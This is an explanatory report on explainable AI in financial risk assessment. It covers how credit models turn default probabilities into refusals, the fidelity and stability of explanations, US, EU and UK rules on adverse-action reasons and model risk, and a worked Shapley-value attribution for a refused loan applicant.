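# Explainable AI and accountability in financial risk assessment

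## What does an explanation of a risk model have to show, and to whom?

Financial risk assessment means estimating how likely a loss is before taking on the risk. Banks estimate whether borrowers will repay, insurers estimate how much policyholders will claim, and security assessors estimate how exposed companies are to attack. Firms have used statistical models for much of this work for decades. Many now also use machine-learning models, which a computer fits to past cases, and some of these are too large for anyone to read. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the set of methods for giving people reasons for such models' outputs.

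The operator of a risk model is the organisation, such as a bank, that runs it and is accountable for its decisions. An auditor, in the broad sense, is anyone who checks the model but did not build it, such as a colleague in another department, an outside firm or a public authority.

### From a probability to a refusal

A credit score condenses what a lender knows about an applicant into one number. The score is usually based on a probability of default (PD), a model's estimate of the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a set period, often twelve months.

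A lender turns a PD into a decision by applying a cut-off. Suppose a lender earns $400 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,600 on one that defaults. Lending pays on average only if (1 − PD) × 400 exceeds PD × 4,600, so the lender approves applicants with a PD below 8% and refuses the rest. Real cut-offs also depend on capital, competition and appetite for risk, and some lenders refer cases near the cut-off to a person. The model supplies only the PD and the lender chooses the cut-off, so a full account of a refusal has to explain both, but explanation methods mostly deal with the PD.

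### What a reader can see in three kinds of model

The logistic scorecard is the traditional design. It adds up weighted inputs to get a number z, and converts z into a PD with the formula PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Take an invented scorecard with two inputs:

z = −4 + 0.6 × (payments missed in the past year) + 2 × (share of the card limit in use)

An applicant who missed one payment and uses half her limit gets z = −2.4 and a PD of 8.3%, just over the cut-off, so the lender refuses her. Without the missed payment, z would be −3 and the PD 4.7%, and she would get the loan. Lenders usually rescale z into points. If 20 points represent a doubling of the odds of repayment, each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by about 17 points. Anyone with the scorecard and a calculator can recompute the decision.

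Gradient-boosted trees replace that single sum with many small decision trees, often several hundred. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (did the applicant miss a payment? is her oldest account less than three years old?) that ends in a number. The training procedure builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and z is the total of all the end numbers. A reader can follow any one tree, but no single number in the model gives the effect of a missed payment, because that effect is spread across hundreds of trees and depends on the other answers. A missed payment may count heavily against a newcomer to credit and hardly at all against someone with a twenty-year record.

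A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple rule (commonly, replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result on, until the last unit produces z. A modest network with 30 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 6,200 adjustable numbers, and usually no single one of them gives the effect of an input on the PD.

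An operator that holds the file for any of these models can print every number in it, so secrecy does not explain why a large model is opaque to its own developers. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor has the further problem that it may never see the file.

### Kinds of explanation, and how they fail

*Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, separates models with built-in explanations from methods that explain a prediction afterwards. The scorecard above is an inherently interpretable model because its structure shows how inputs become the score. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is built. Two widely used post hoc methods, SHAP and LIME, give each input a weight in the result. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision. In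 Wilson's example, $5,000 more income would have secured the loan.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the refusal at 8.3%. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all applicants, such as the PD rising as people use more of their card limit. An accurate global explanation can be useless to an individual. Missed payments may be the most influential input across a bank's portfolio but have nothing to do with why the bank refused an applicant with a clean record.

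Wilson, drawing on work by Moreno, describes post hoc methods as "models of models". They can therefore be wrong even when the underlying model works well.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Suppose a boosted-tree model gives the applicant a PD of 8.3%, and an explanation method attributes this to her missed payment. If the operator deletes the missed payment from her record, reruns the model and gets 8.2%, that is good evidence that the explanation has low fidelity.

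Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or slightly alters the input. If a second run on the same applicant replaces "missed payment" with "short credit history" as the main reason, while the probability of default stays at 8.3%, the explanation is unstable.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is accurate. A loan officer will readily believe that a missed payment led to a rejection, even if the model based its decision mostly on the applicant's postcode.

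An explanation can be stable and plausible without being faithful to the model. A method that returned "too much debt" for every refused applicant would be stable and, to most readers, plausible, but it would be faithful only when debt happened to be the model's reason. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) list much the same weaknesses in existing techniques in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They cite inaccuracy, instability and the risk of misleading explanations. Someone who has only the explanation can judge little beyond its plausibility, because testing fidelity or stability requires access to the model.

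### How many firms use such models

The newest central-bank figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises caution in comparing the two years because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. It adds that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. The 86% figure also covers many uses of AI besides scoring. Generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, accounts for 56% of the systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

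Estimates of how many firms use AI for credit risk vary widely. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* reports that in the Bank's 2024 survey, 16% of firms used AI for credit risk assessment and a further 19% planned to. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts AI credit risk modelling at 54% of financial firms, but that figure includes pilots, and 203 of the 352 financial firms surveyed are fintechs. The two figures don't really conflict, because the British sample includes insurers and asset managers, many of which make no consumer loans. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders, all but one of whom said their bank uses AI in credit and risk decisions. It also found that 63% would accept a black-box model, one that gives little or no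 view of how it decides, if it performed better than an explainable one. The software companies SAS and Microsoft took part in that research and sell to banks, which is a reason to treat its figures as an upper bound.

Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the AI users in the 2024 UK survey, which had 118 respondents, said they had only a "partial understanding" of their systems. Much of the gap lies in third-party systems. In the 2026 results, according to Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from third parties. Legal 500 reports that third-party systems make up 53% of those that firms rate as highly material, and that for these 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts. For many important systems, then, operators seem to depend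 largely on what the vendor tells them about the model. However, these figures cover all kinds of AI, and a firm can report deep understanding without using any explanation method.

Insurance supervisors favour feature attribution methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance from the supervisors' international association under which insurers could deploy complex systems provided they also use tools such as LIME or Shapley values, the basis of SHAP.

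### Who needs an explanation, and for what decision

There is no generally agreed definition of explainability, and existing definitions differ mainly in who has to understand the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several. US agencies define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers for soundness, defines it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD's definition starts from the people affected by the outcome. More recently, in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a working group on generative AI adopts an "outcomes-based" definition that leaves out the inner workings almost entirely and centres on understanding decisions and on whether systems behave as intended.

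It helps to start from what each person has to decide.

| Audience | Decision | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Correct an error, change something and reapply, or dispute the refusal | The reasons that moved this decision, in plain words, and a route to challenge it |
| Loan officer | Follow the score or refer the case upward | A local explanation, plus a warning when the case is unlike those in the training data |
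| Internal validator | Approve the model, restrict it or send it back | Access to the model, its global behaviour, its test results and its known limits |
| Internal audit | Report whether developers and validators followed the firm's rules | Dated records of versions, tests, approvals and overrides |
| Supervisor | Accept the operator's use of the model or intervene | Evidence that the operator understands and controls the model |
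| Certification body | Grant or withhold a certificate that a product or organisation meets a standard | Tests that an outsider can repeat on an identified version |

For the applicant, the FCA's published examples of good and poor practice set a fairly modest standard. As Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) relates, the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail. It wants consumers to understand when a firm is using AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. A refused borrower needs more than that. She would learn that a model was involved and where to complain, but not that one missed payment cost her the loan. (US law goes further and requires specific reasons.)

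Loan officers are the readers most at risk of being misled by a plausible but wrong explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that, under US supervisory guidance, business staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs make no sense. But Wilson warns that users often trust AI outputs without examining them. A convincing explanation gives loan officers less reason to examine the output.

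Validators have to judge whether a model is conceptually sound, independently of the people who built it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, where several participants said that validation's emphasis on tracing inputs to outputs was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Their argument is strong for generative and agentic systems, which they mainly had in mind, but weaker for a credit model with thirty inputs. The firms making it also have an interest in faster approval, since participants in the same discussions blamed cautious risk functions for possible delays.

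A supervisor mainly needs to know that the operator's staff can follow each score, and has less need to follow each one itself. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, took this position in 2001, when it was preparing to let banks use internal ratings to calculate capital for credit risk. It said that a black box that a bank's own personnel did not understand gave no confidence in its ratings or probabilities of default. Opacity remains a concern, and 56% of the 130 financial authorities in the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance count it and lack of explainability among the main risks of AI.

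### Accountability, and what operators claim

A decision is accountable when the operator can state what it decided and why, someone else can check that statement, the person affected can contest the decision, and an identifiable person or organisation answers for it if it was wrong. An explanation provides the statement and may help people check it and contest the decision, but it cannot create a complaints procedure or determine which manager is responsible. The FCA found firms that had deployed AI tools before settling their governance. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* says that, as a result, nobody had a clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions when risks emerged.

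The parties also disagree about who should be held responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators place primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often prefer to decide responsibility case by case. The FCA says firms remain responsible for what their AI does, whoever supplied it.

An operator that defends a model with explanations may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

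The narrowest claim is that particular inputs drove a particular decision, for example that the lender refused an applicant because of her missed payment and her card balance. A local explanation is direct evidence for this claim, but the claim is only as reliable as the explanation is faithful to the model.

Operators also claim that a model does not rely on forbidden inputs, such as ethnicity, or on stand-ins for them. They can easily show that the data have no ethnicity column, but ruling out stand-ins is harder. Wilson gives the examples of zip codes, which can track ethnicity or socioeconomic status, and purchase histories, which can track gender. Seeing "zip code" among the reasons for a refusal does not by itself show whether it is standing in for ethnicity. Checking this requires results for many applicants from different groups.

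A third claim is that the model performs as documented. If the documentation gives a group of borrowers an 8% probability of default, about eight in every hundred should default. Only repayment records can show whether they do, even if every individual score has been explained perfectly.

Finally, the operator claims that the model in use is the one that was examined. Suppose a validator approves a version in March and the vendor replaces it in June. The test results still hold for the March version, and an explanation method run on that version will still give accurate reasons for its scores, but those reasons may not apply to a borrower who asks for a loan in July. Members of the Bank of England's consortium made a related point about generative AI systems, whose component models can change independently of one another.

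## What must lenders and their models explain under current rules?

Lenders must explain their decisions to the applicants they refuse and their models to the regulators who supervise them. US law treats these as separate duties. In 2026 the federal banking agencies relaxed the duty to regulators, but applicants kept their right to reasons. In the EU, courts and legislators have been expanding the explanations applicants can demand.

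### What a refused applicant gets in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, age and several other grounds. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send the applicant an adverse action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or states her right to them. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application. Under the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender doesn't give sufficient reasons by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards.

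The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and interprets the regulation. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, makes fidelity a legal requirement by stating that reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender must name every factor that was a principal reason for its decision, even if the applicant would struggle to see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of an applicant's car as an example. A lender whose model marks people down for old cars must say so when that is a principal reason, and may not substitute a more sensible-sounding one.

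The duty is otherwise limited. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. For the invented applicant whose PD was just over the cut-off, a notice listing her missed payment and card balance would probably satisfy the rule. She would not learn how close she came to approval, or that she would have got the loan without the missed payment.

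The reasons in the notice must come from whatever led to the refusal, whether that was a score, a person's review or both. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes and a loan officer then turns her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer refuses her after a review, they must come from both. Some lenders also refuse applicants automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and they must then disclose that fact.

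The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). Under the CFPB's commentary, this disclosure does not satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA, which entitles the applicant to the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan. Those reasons may differ from the factors that lowered a credit bureau's score.

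The commentary gives lenders some choice in how they pick the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants, or it can use any other method with substantially similar results. Both named methods assume that every factor has its own score, as in a scorecard. Lenders that use boosted trees or neural networks first need an explanation method to produce equivalent scores, and the law does not specify how faithful that method must be or how anyone should test it.

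### Complexity as an excuse

According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), creditors must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. On that reading, a lender that cannot explain a model's refusals should not use the model to refuse people.

Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) says that lenders using AI or complex credit models may not simply tick the nearest reason if it does not accurately and specifically identify the real one. A model that draws on hundreds of inputs will often refuse people for reasons the checklist's drafters did not anticipate, so this circular probably mattered more to everyday practice than the first.

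The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents. The practical effect is limited, because the circular stated how the bureau interpreted the law, and the law itself has not changed. Section 1002.9 still requires specific reasons, the commentary still requires accurate ones, and neither contains an exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have an explicit warning from the regulator that complexity is no defence, and its withdrawal may mean that the bureau intends to enforce these requirements less strictly.

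### The April 2026 rule

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, made a larger change by removing the "effects test". Under that test, a lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender could not justify it. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and it barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria in special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise not get credit.

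The rule amends sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 but does not change the notice duty in section 1002.9. Under its revised commentary, lenders must still notify people whom they reject for a special purpose programme, "as required by § 1002.9".

The rule does weaken the pressure on operators to check that a model does not use stand-ins for forbidden inputs. Under the effects test, a plaintiff could challenge a model that used postcode as a stand-in for race, whatever the lender had intended. The revised commentary covers such a stand-in only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on protected grounds. Training can produce a stand-in that no developer chose, and a developer who never looked for one can honestly deny having intended it. A refused applicant would still see "postcode" on her notice if it was a principal reason, but she could no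 longer challenge its use under federal credit law based on its effects alone.

Lenders still have some reason to ask about unintended effects, because state fair-lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for them, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB over the changes on 27 May 2026. They did not seek a preliminary injunction, and the written arguments run to 12 January 2027, so the new rule governs lending at least until then.

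Regulation B lets a scoring system use an applicant's age as a predictor only if the system is statistically sound. The revised commentary bears on whether such a model performs as documented, because it requires the lender to revalidate the system on its own data often enough to keep it statistically sound. The lender can do this, for example, by checking what share of borrowers in each score band fell behind on payments.

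### What US bank supervisors expect

The main US text on checking models was a 2011 guidance letter called SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026. On that date, the three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2).

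SR 26-2 describes model validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including how reliable it is and where its limits lie. Validation has three components:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, such as its assumptions, its choice of data and the testing that developers did.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- Ongoing monitoring tracks whether performance holds up as products, customers and markets change.

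The agencies discuss explanation methods under conceptual soundness. They write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, but that in others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. This concession is sensible for machine learning, because a boosted-tree model has no economic theory for a validator to review. But the wording also makes explanation optional, since a bank could support a credit model's soundness by benchmarking it against another model, without explaining either.

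The guidance covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, including neural networks that estimate PDs. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and draft recommendations, it has to work out suitable controls under its general risk management, even if that model influences the same decision as a model the guidance covers. The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Small banks must give applicants reasons as accurate as those from large banks, but they have much less supervisory guidance on how to ensure that accuracy.

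Enforcement has changed notably under SR 26-2, which states that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote still allows supervisory action for violations of law, or for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank can't explain its credit model would therefore need to link that failure to such a violation or practice. For example, an adverse action notice that gives inaccurate reasons violates Regulation B.

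The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and its model risk handbook for examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing before the handbook was rescinded, report that it called for a judgment on whether a model's level of explainability suited its use, and that it told examiners to assess whether banks' own risk ratings of models took explainability into account. Expectations of business staff have also softened. The 2011 guidance expected them to be able to question a model's assumptions, whereas SR 26-2 says that managers "may raise questions".

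SR 26-2 keeps "effective challenge" from the older approach, meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. It also acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still describes understanding a purchased model's design, development data and performance as sound practice for the bank. Many firms rely mainly on vendor assurances for their most important systems, so this may be the part of the guidance they are furthest from following.

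The agencies say they are tailoring the rules to each bank's risks after years of industry feedback. This approach has some merit, because a uniform checklist can produce a lot of paperwork about models that hardly matter. But a supervisor who has given up criticism as a first response will tend to find out about a misunderstood model only after it has caused losses or a breach of the law. The OCC's bulletin also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so the gap in coverage may not last.

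### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the EU, the applicant's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

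In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. The agency then owes that person an explanation, so they do not have to get one from a lender that may not know how the score was calculated. For years, lenders could argue that rights over automated decisions did not apply when an agency had only supplied a score and the lender's staff had made the decision. The ruling largely removed that argument.

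In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a credit agency must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

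The company had disclosed a score to her and explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in the calculation. But that score showed her to have very good credit standing. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, there were clear indications that the information was contrary to the facts, because the actual profiling had led to her being judged unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation she received appeared to concern a different result from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

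An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city refused, saying the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had given her nothing further. She challenged the refusal, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

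The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form that lets her understand which of her data the agency used and how. The complexity of the model does not excuse the agency from giving one. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would count as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

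That suggestion comes close to a counterfactual explanation, which makes the EU right quite different from the American one. A US notice names the factors but can leave out what would have changed the outcome. The explanation the Court suggests would tell the hypothetical loan applicant that she would have qualified without the missed payment, which is more useful to someone who wants to reapply. This differs from giving the principal reasons, though, because a higher income might also have changed the decision even if income had little to do with the refusal.

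The Court considered two possible explanations for the conflict between the score and the refusal. If the agency had never shown CK the profile on which the operator acted, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data. If the two results differed, the agency would have to explain the difference and how it reached the result the operator relied on. The Court left it to the court in Vienna to establish which had happened.

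The Court also held that a company cannot refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrecy. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

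The Vienna court had worried that a right to information means little if the company can supply false information and the person can't check it. The ruling only partly addresses this. It requires an account of what the company actually did, so an inaccurate explanation breaks the law. But it gave CK no general right to the expert's list of other people's scores, and without material like that, or access to the model, she can't test the account herself. An authority that can see the protected information is much better placed to test it, if it has the staff and is willing. The dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and the Luxembourg judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour.

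### New EU rules for AI and consumer credit

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the companies that use it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. A bank that buys a scoring model would have a legal basis for demanding information that it now has to negotiate for.

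Article 86 gives an applicant the right to ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision was based on the system's output and significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it mostly covers cases in which a person made the final decision.

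The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring, so banks will go without the Article 13 information for more than another year.

National rules under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. Under Article 18 of the directive, borrowers whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give their own view and request a review by a person. A lender that rejects them must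 tell them if it relied on automated processing and how they can contest the result. Under the GDPR, a lender can avoid the strongest duties by having an employee make a real decision, but the directive's right to an explanation still applies in that case because it covers any assessment that involves automated processing.

### How far supervisors can insist

In the UK, the PRA has issued model risk principles for banks that fall between the old and new American approaches. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2023 text requires banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. The PRA also treats lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. Banks may therefore use an opaque credit model, but it will face closer scrutiny.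 The US guidance also links complexity to risk and risk to oversight, but it states that supervisors won't criticise banks for departing from it.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that this arrangement, like much of the guidance they reviewed, places the strictest explainability requirements on the models least able to meet them. They doubt that supervisors could enforce a strict rule, because they think nobody can conclusively attribute a deep neural network's output to particular combinations of inputs. There is also no agreed measure of whether a post hoc explanation is correct or complete, so supervisors have no fixed standard for deciding when a bank has explained enough.

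Existing rules make the problem worse in several ways. Most do not distinguish between audiences, although most borrowers will not understand an explanation that satisfies a validator. Some require banks to follow a set procedure when a model changes, without defining what counts as a change in a model that updates itself as new data arrive. Bank capital rules require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch supervisors have noted that AI can produce unintuitive estimates that turn out to be better than those of traditional models. Authorities disagree about vendor models. Japan's authority accepts that a bank may have to validate them using the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a model is not fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

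The paper proposes letting banks trade some explainability for performance. As a first step, supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it predicts in a range of quite different scenarios. The more consequential step would be a waiver allowing a bank to use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models, the shortfall is limited, and the use is not too risky.

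Under the waiver, the bank, and sometimes an outside party, would repeatedly test whether the model gives stable results. The bank would also monitor outputs, tighten control of its data and keep people overseeing the system. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions, and the bank would have to be ready to stop using it quickly if its flaws could seriously hurt the bank or its customers. For models that set a bank's own capital requirements, where an error weakens its protection against losses, the authors suggest limiting complex models to certain kinds of exposure or imposing a higher minimum on the result.

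This arrangement is reasonable for a supervisor, whose main concern is whether the model is reliable, and most of the safeguards test reliability directly. One weak point is the condition that the shortfall be limited. Without an accepted measure of how good an explanation is, a bank and its supervisor will find it hard to agree on how far a model falls short. The international association of insurance supervisors takes a more cautious approach, according to the paper, and suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. The better choice depends on how much accuracy a lender loses by using a simpler model, and according to Canadian work cited in the paper, complex models do not always predict better.

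The bargain is less useful to a refused borrower. With better predictions, a lender may wrongly refuse fewer people, but the borrower still doesn't learn why she was refused. An accurate model does not excuse a lender from giving reasons under Regulation B or the GDPR. A bank with a waiver from its supervisor would still have to give specific and truthful reasons for each refusal, even though it had admitted that it could not fully explain its model.

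## How do explanation methods turn a risk score into reasons?

A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network finds its reasons for a refusal by running the model on altered versions of the application and seeing how the predicted probability of default changes. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search work this way. They try different alterations and summarise the results differently, so they can give different reasons for the same refusal.

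### Dividing the gap between two scores

A hypothetical applicant has a probability of default (PD) of 22%, and her lender refuses anyone with a PD above 15%. She differs from a reference applicant with a PD of 5% in three ways: high card use (U), a missed payment (M) and a short credit history (H). A feature attribution has to divide the gap of 17 percentage points among these three inputs.

The lender starts by running the model on every mixture of the two applicants:

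| Inputs taken from the refused applicant | PD |
|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 5% |
| U | 9% |
| M | 11% |
| H | 6% |
| U and M | 21% |
| U and H | 10% |
| M and H | 12% |
| U, M and H (the refused applicant) | 22% |

The simplest method is to change the reference applicant's inputs to match the refused applicant's, one at a time, and record how much each change adds to the risk score. The results depend on the order of the changes. High card use adds 4 percentage points if it comes first (5% to 9%) but 10 if the missed payment is already included (11% to 21%). Together, the two inputs add 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, so the method needs a rule for dividing those 6 points between them.

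Lloyd Shapley solved an equivalent problem in 1953, for players in a cooperative game who have to share what they earn together. He averaged each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. For a model with n inputs, his formula gives input i the share

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs, not including i, that already have the refused applicant's values, and |S| is how many there are. The term v(S) is the model's output when every other input has the reference value. The second bracket is therefore the rise in PD from adding i to S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the sum runs over every possible S. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which it comes second, and 1/3 when it comes last:

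- U: 1/3 × (9 − 5) + 1/6 × (21 − 11) + 1/6 × (10 − 6) + 1/3 × (22 − 12) = 7
- M: 1/3 × (11 − 5) + 1/6 × (21 − 9) + 1/6 × (12 − 6) + 1/3 × (22 − 10) = 9
- H: 1/3 × (6 − 5) + 1/6 × (10 − 9) + 1/6 × (12 − 11) + 1/3 × (22 − 21) = 1

The shares add up to 17, the whole gap. Card use gets the 4 points it adds by itself plus half of the shared 6, and the missed payment gets the 6 it adds by itself plus the other half.

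*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that Shapley's formula is the only additive way of assigning contributions to inputs that has three properties: the contributions sum to the model's output, an absent input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. The proof assumes a particular way of representing absent inputs, and that choice is contentious.

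Splitting a joint effect equally is a convention, though apparently one that people find natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) told 34 people recruited online that a patient's disease risk had risen from 20 to 80 because he had both a fever and a cough. When participants were asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, an equal split was the most popular answer.

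In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to loan refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. They prefer to divide the gap in log-odds, the number z that a scorecard converts into a PD, because developers usually fit models on that scale. This hardly changes the shares for the invented applicant. M gets 53% of the gap on either scale, and U gets 40% on the log-odds scale instead of 41%. But most of the joint effect disappears, because card use adds 0.63 to the log-odds without the missed payment and 0.77 with it. The 6 shared points therefore came largely from the curve that turns log-odds into percentages. An analyst who tells a loan officer that two factors "reinforce each other" should specify the scale.

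### The reference point

Another approved applicant also has high card use, but has a long history and no missed payment. That applicant's PD is 9%, which is 13 percentage points lower than the woman's. In this comparison, her missed payment accounts for 12 of those points and her short history for 1. Card use accounts for none, because the two applicants do not differ in it.

The model and the decision are the same, but a reason that accounted for 41% of the first gap no longer appears. Both attributions are correct, because each divides a different gap. But the lender chooses the reference applicant, so it has some control over which reasons the refused applicant gets.

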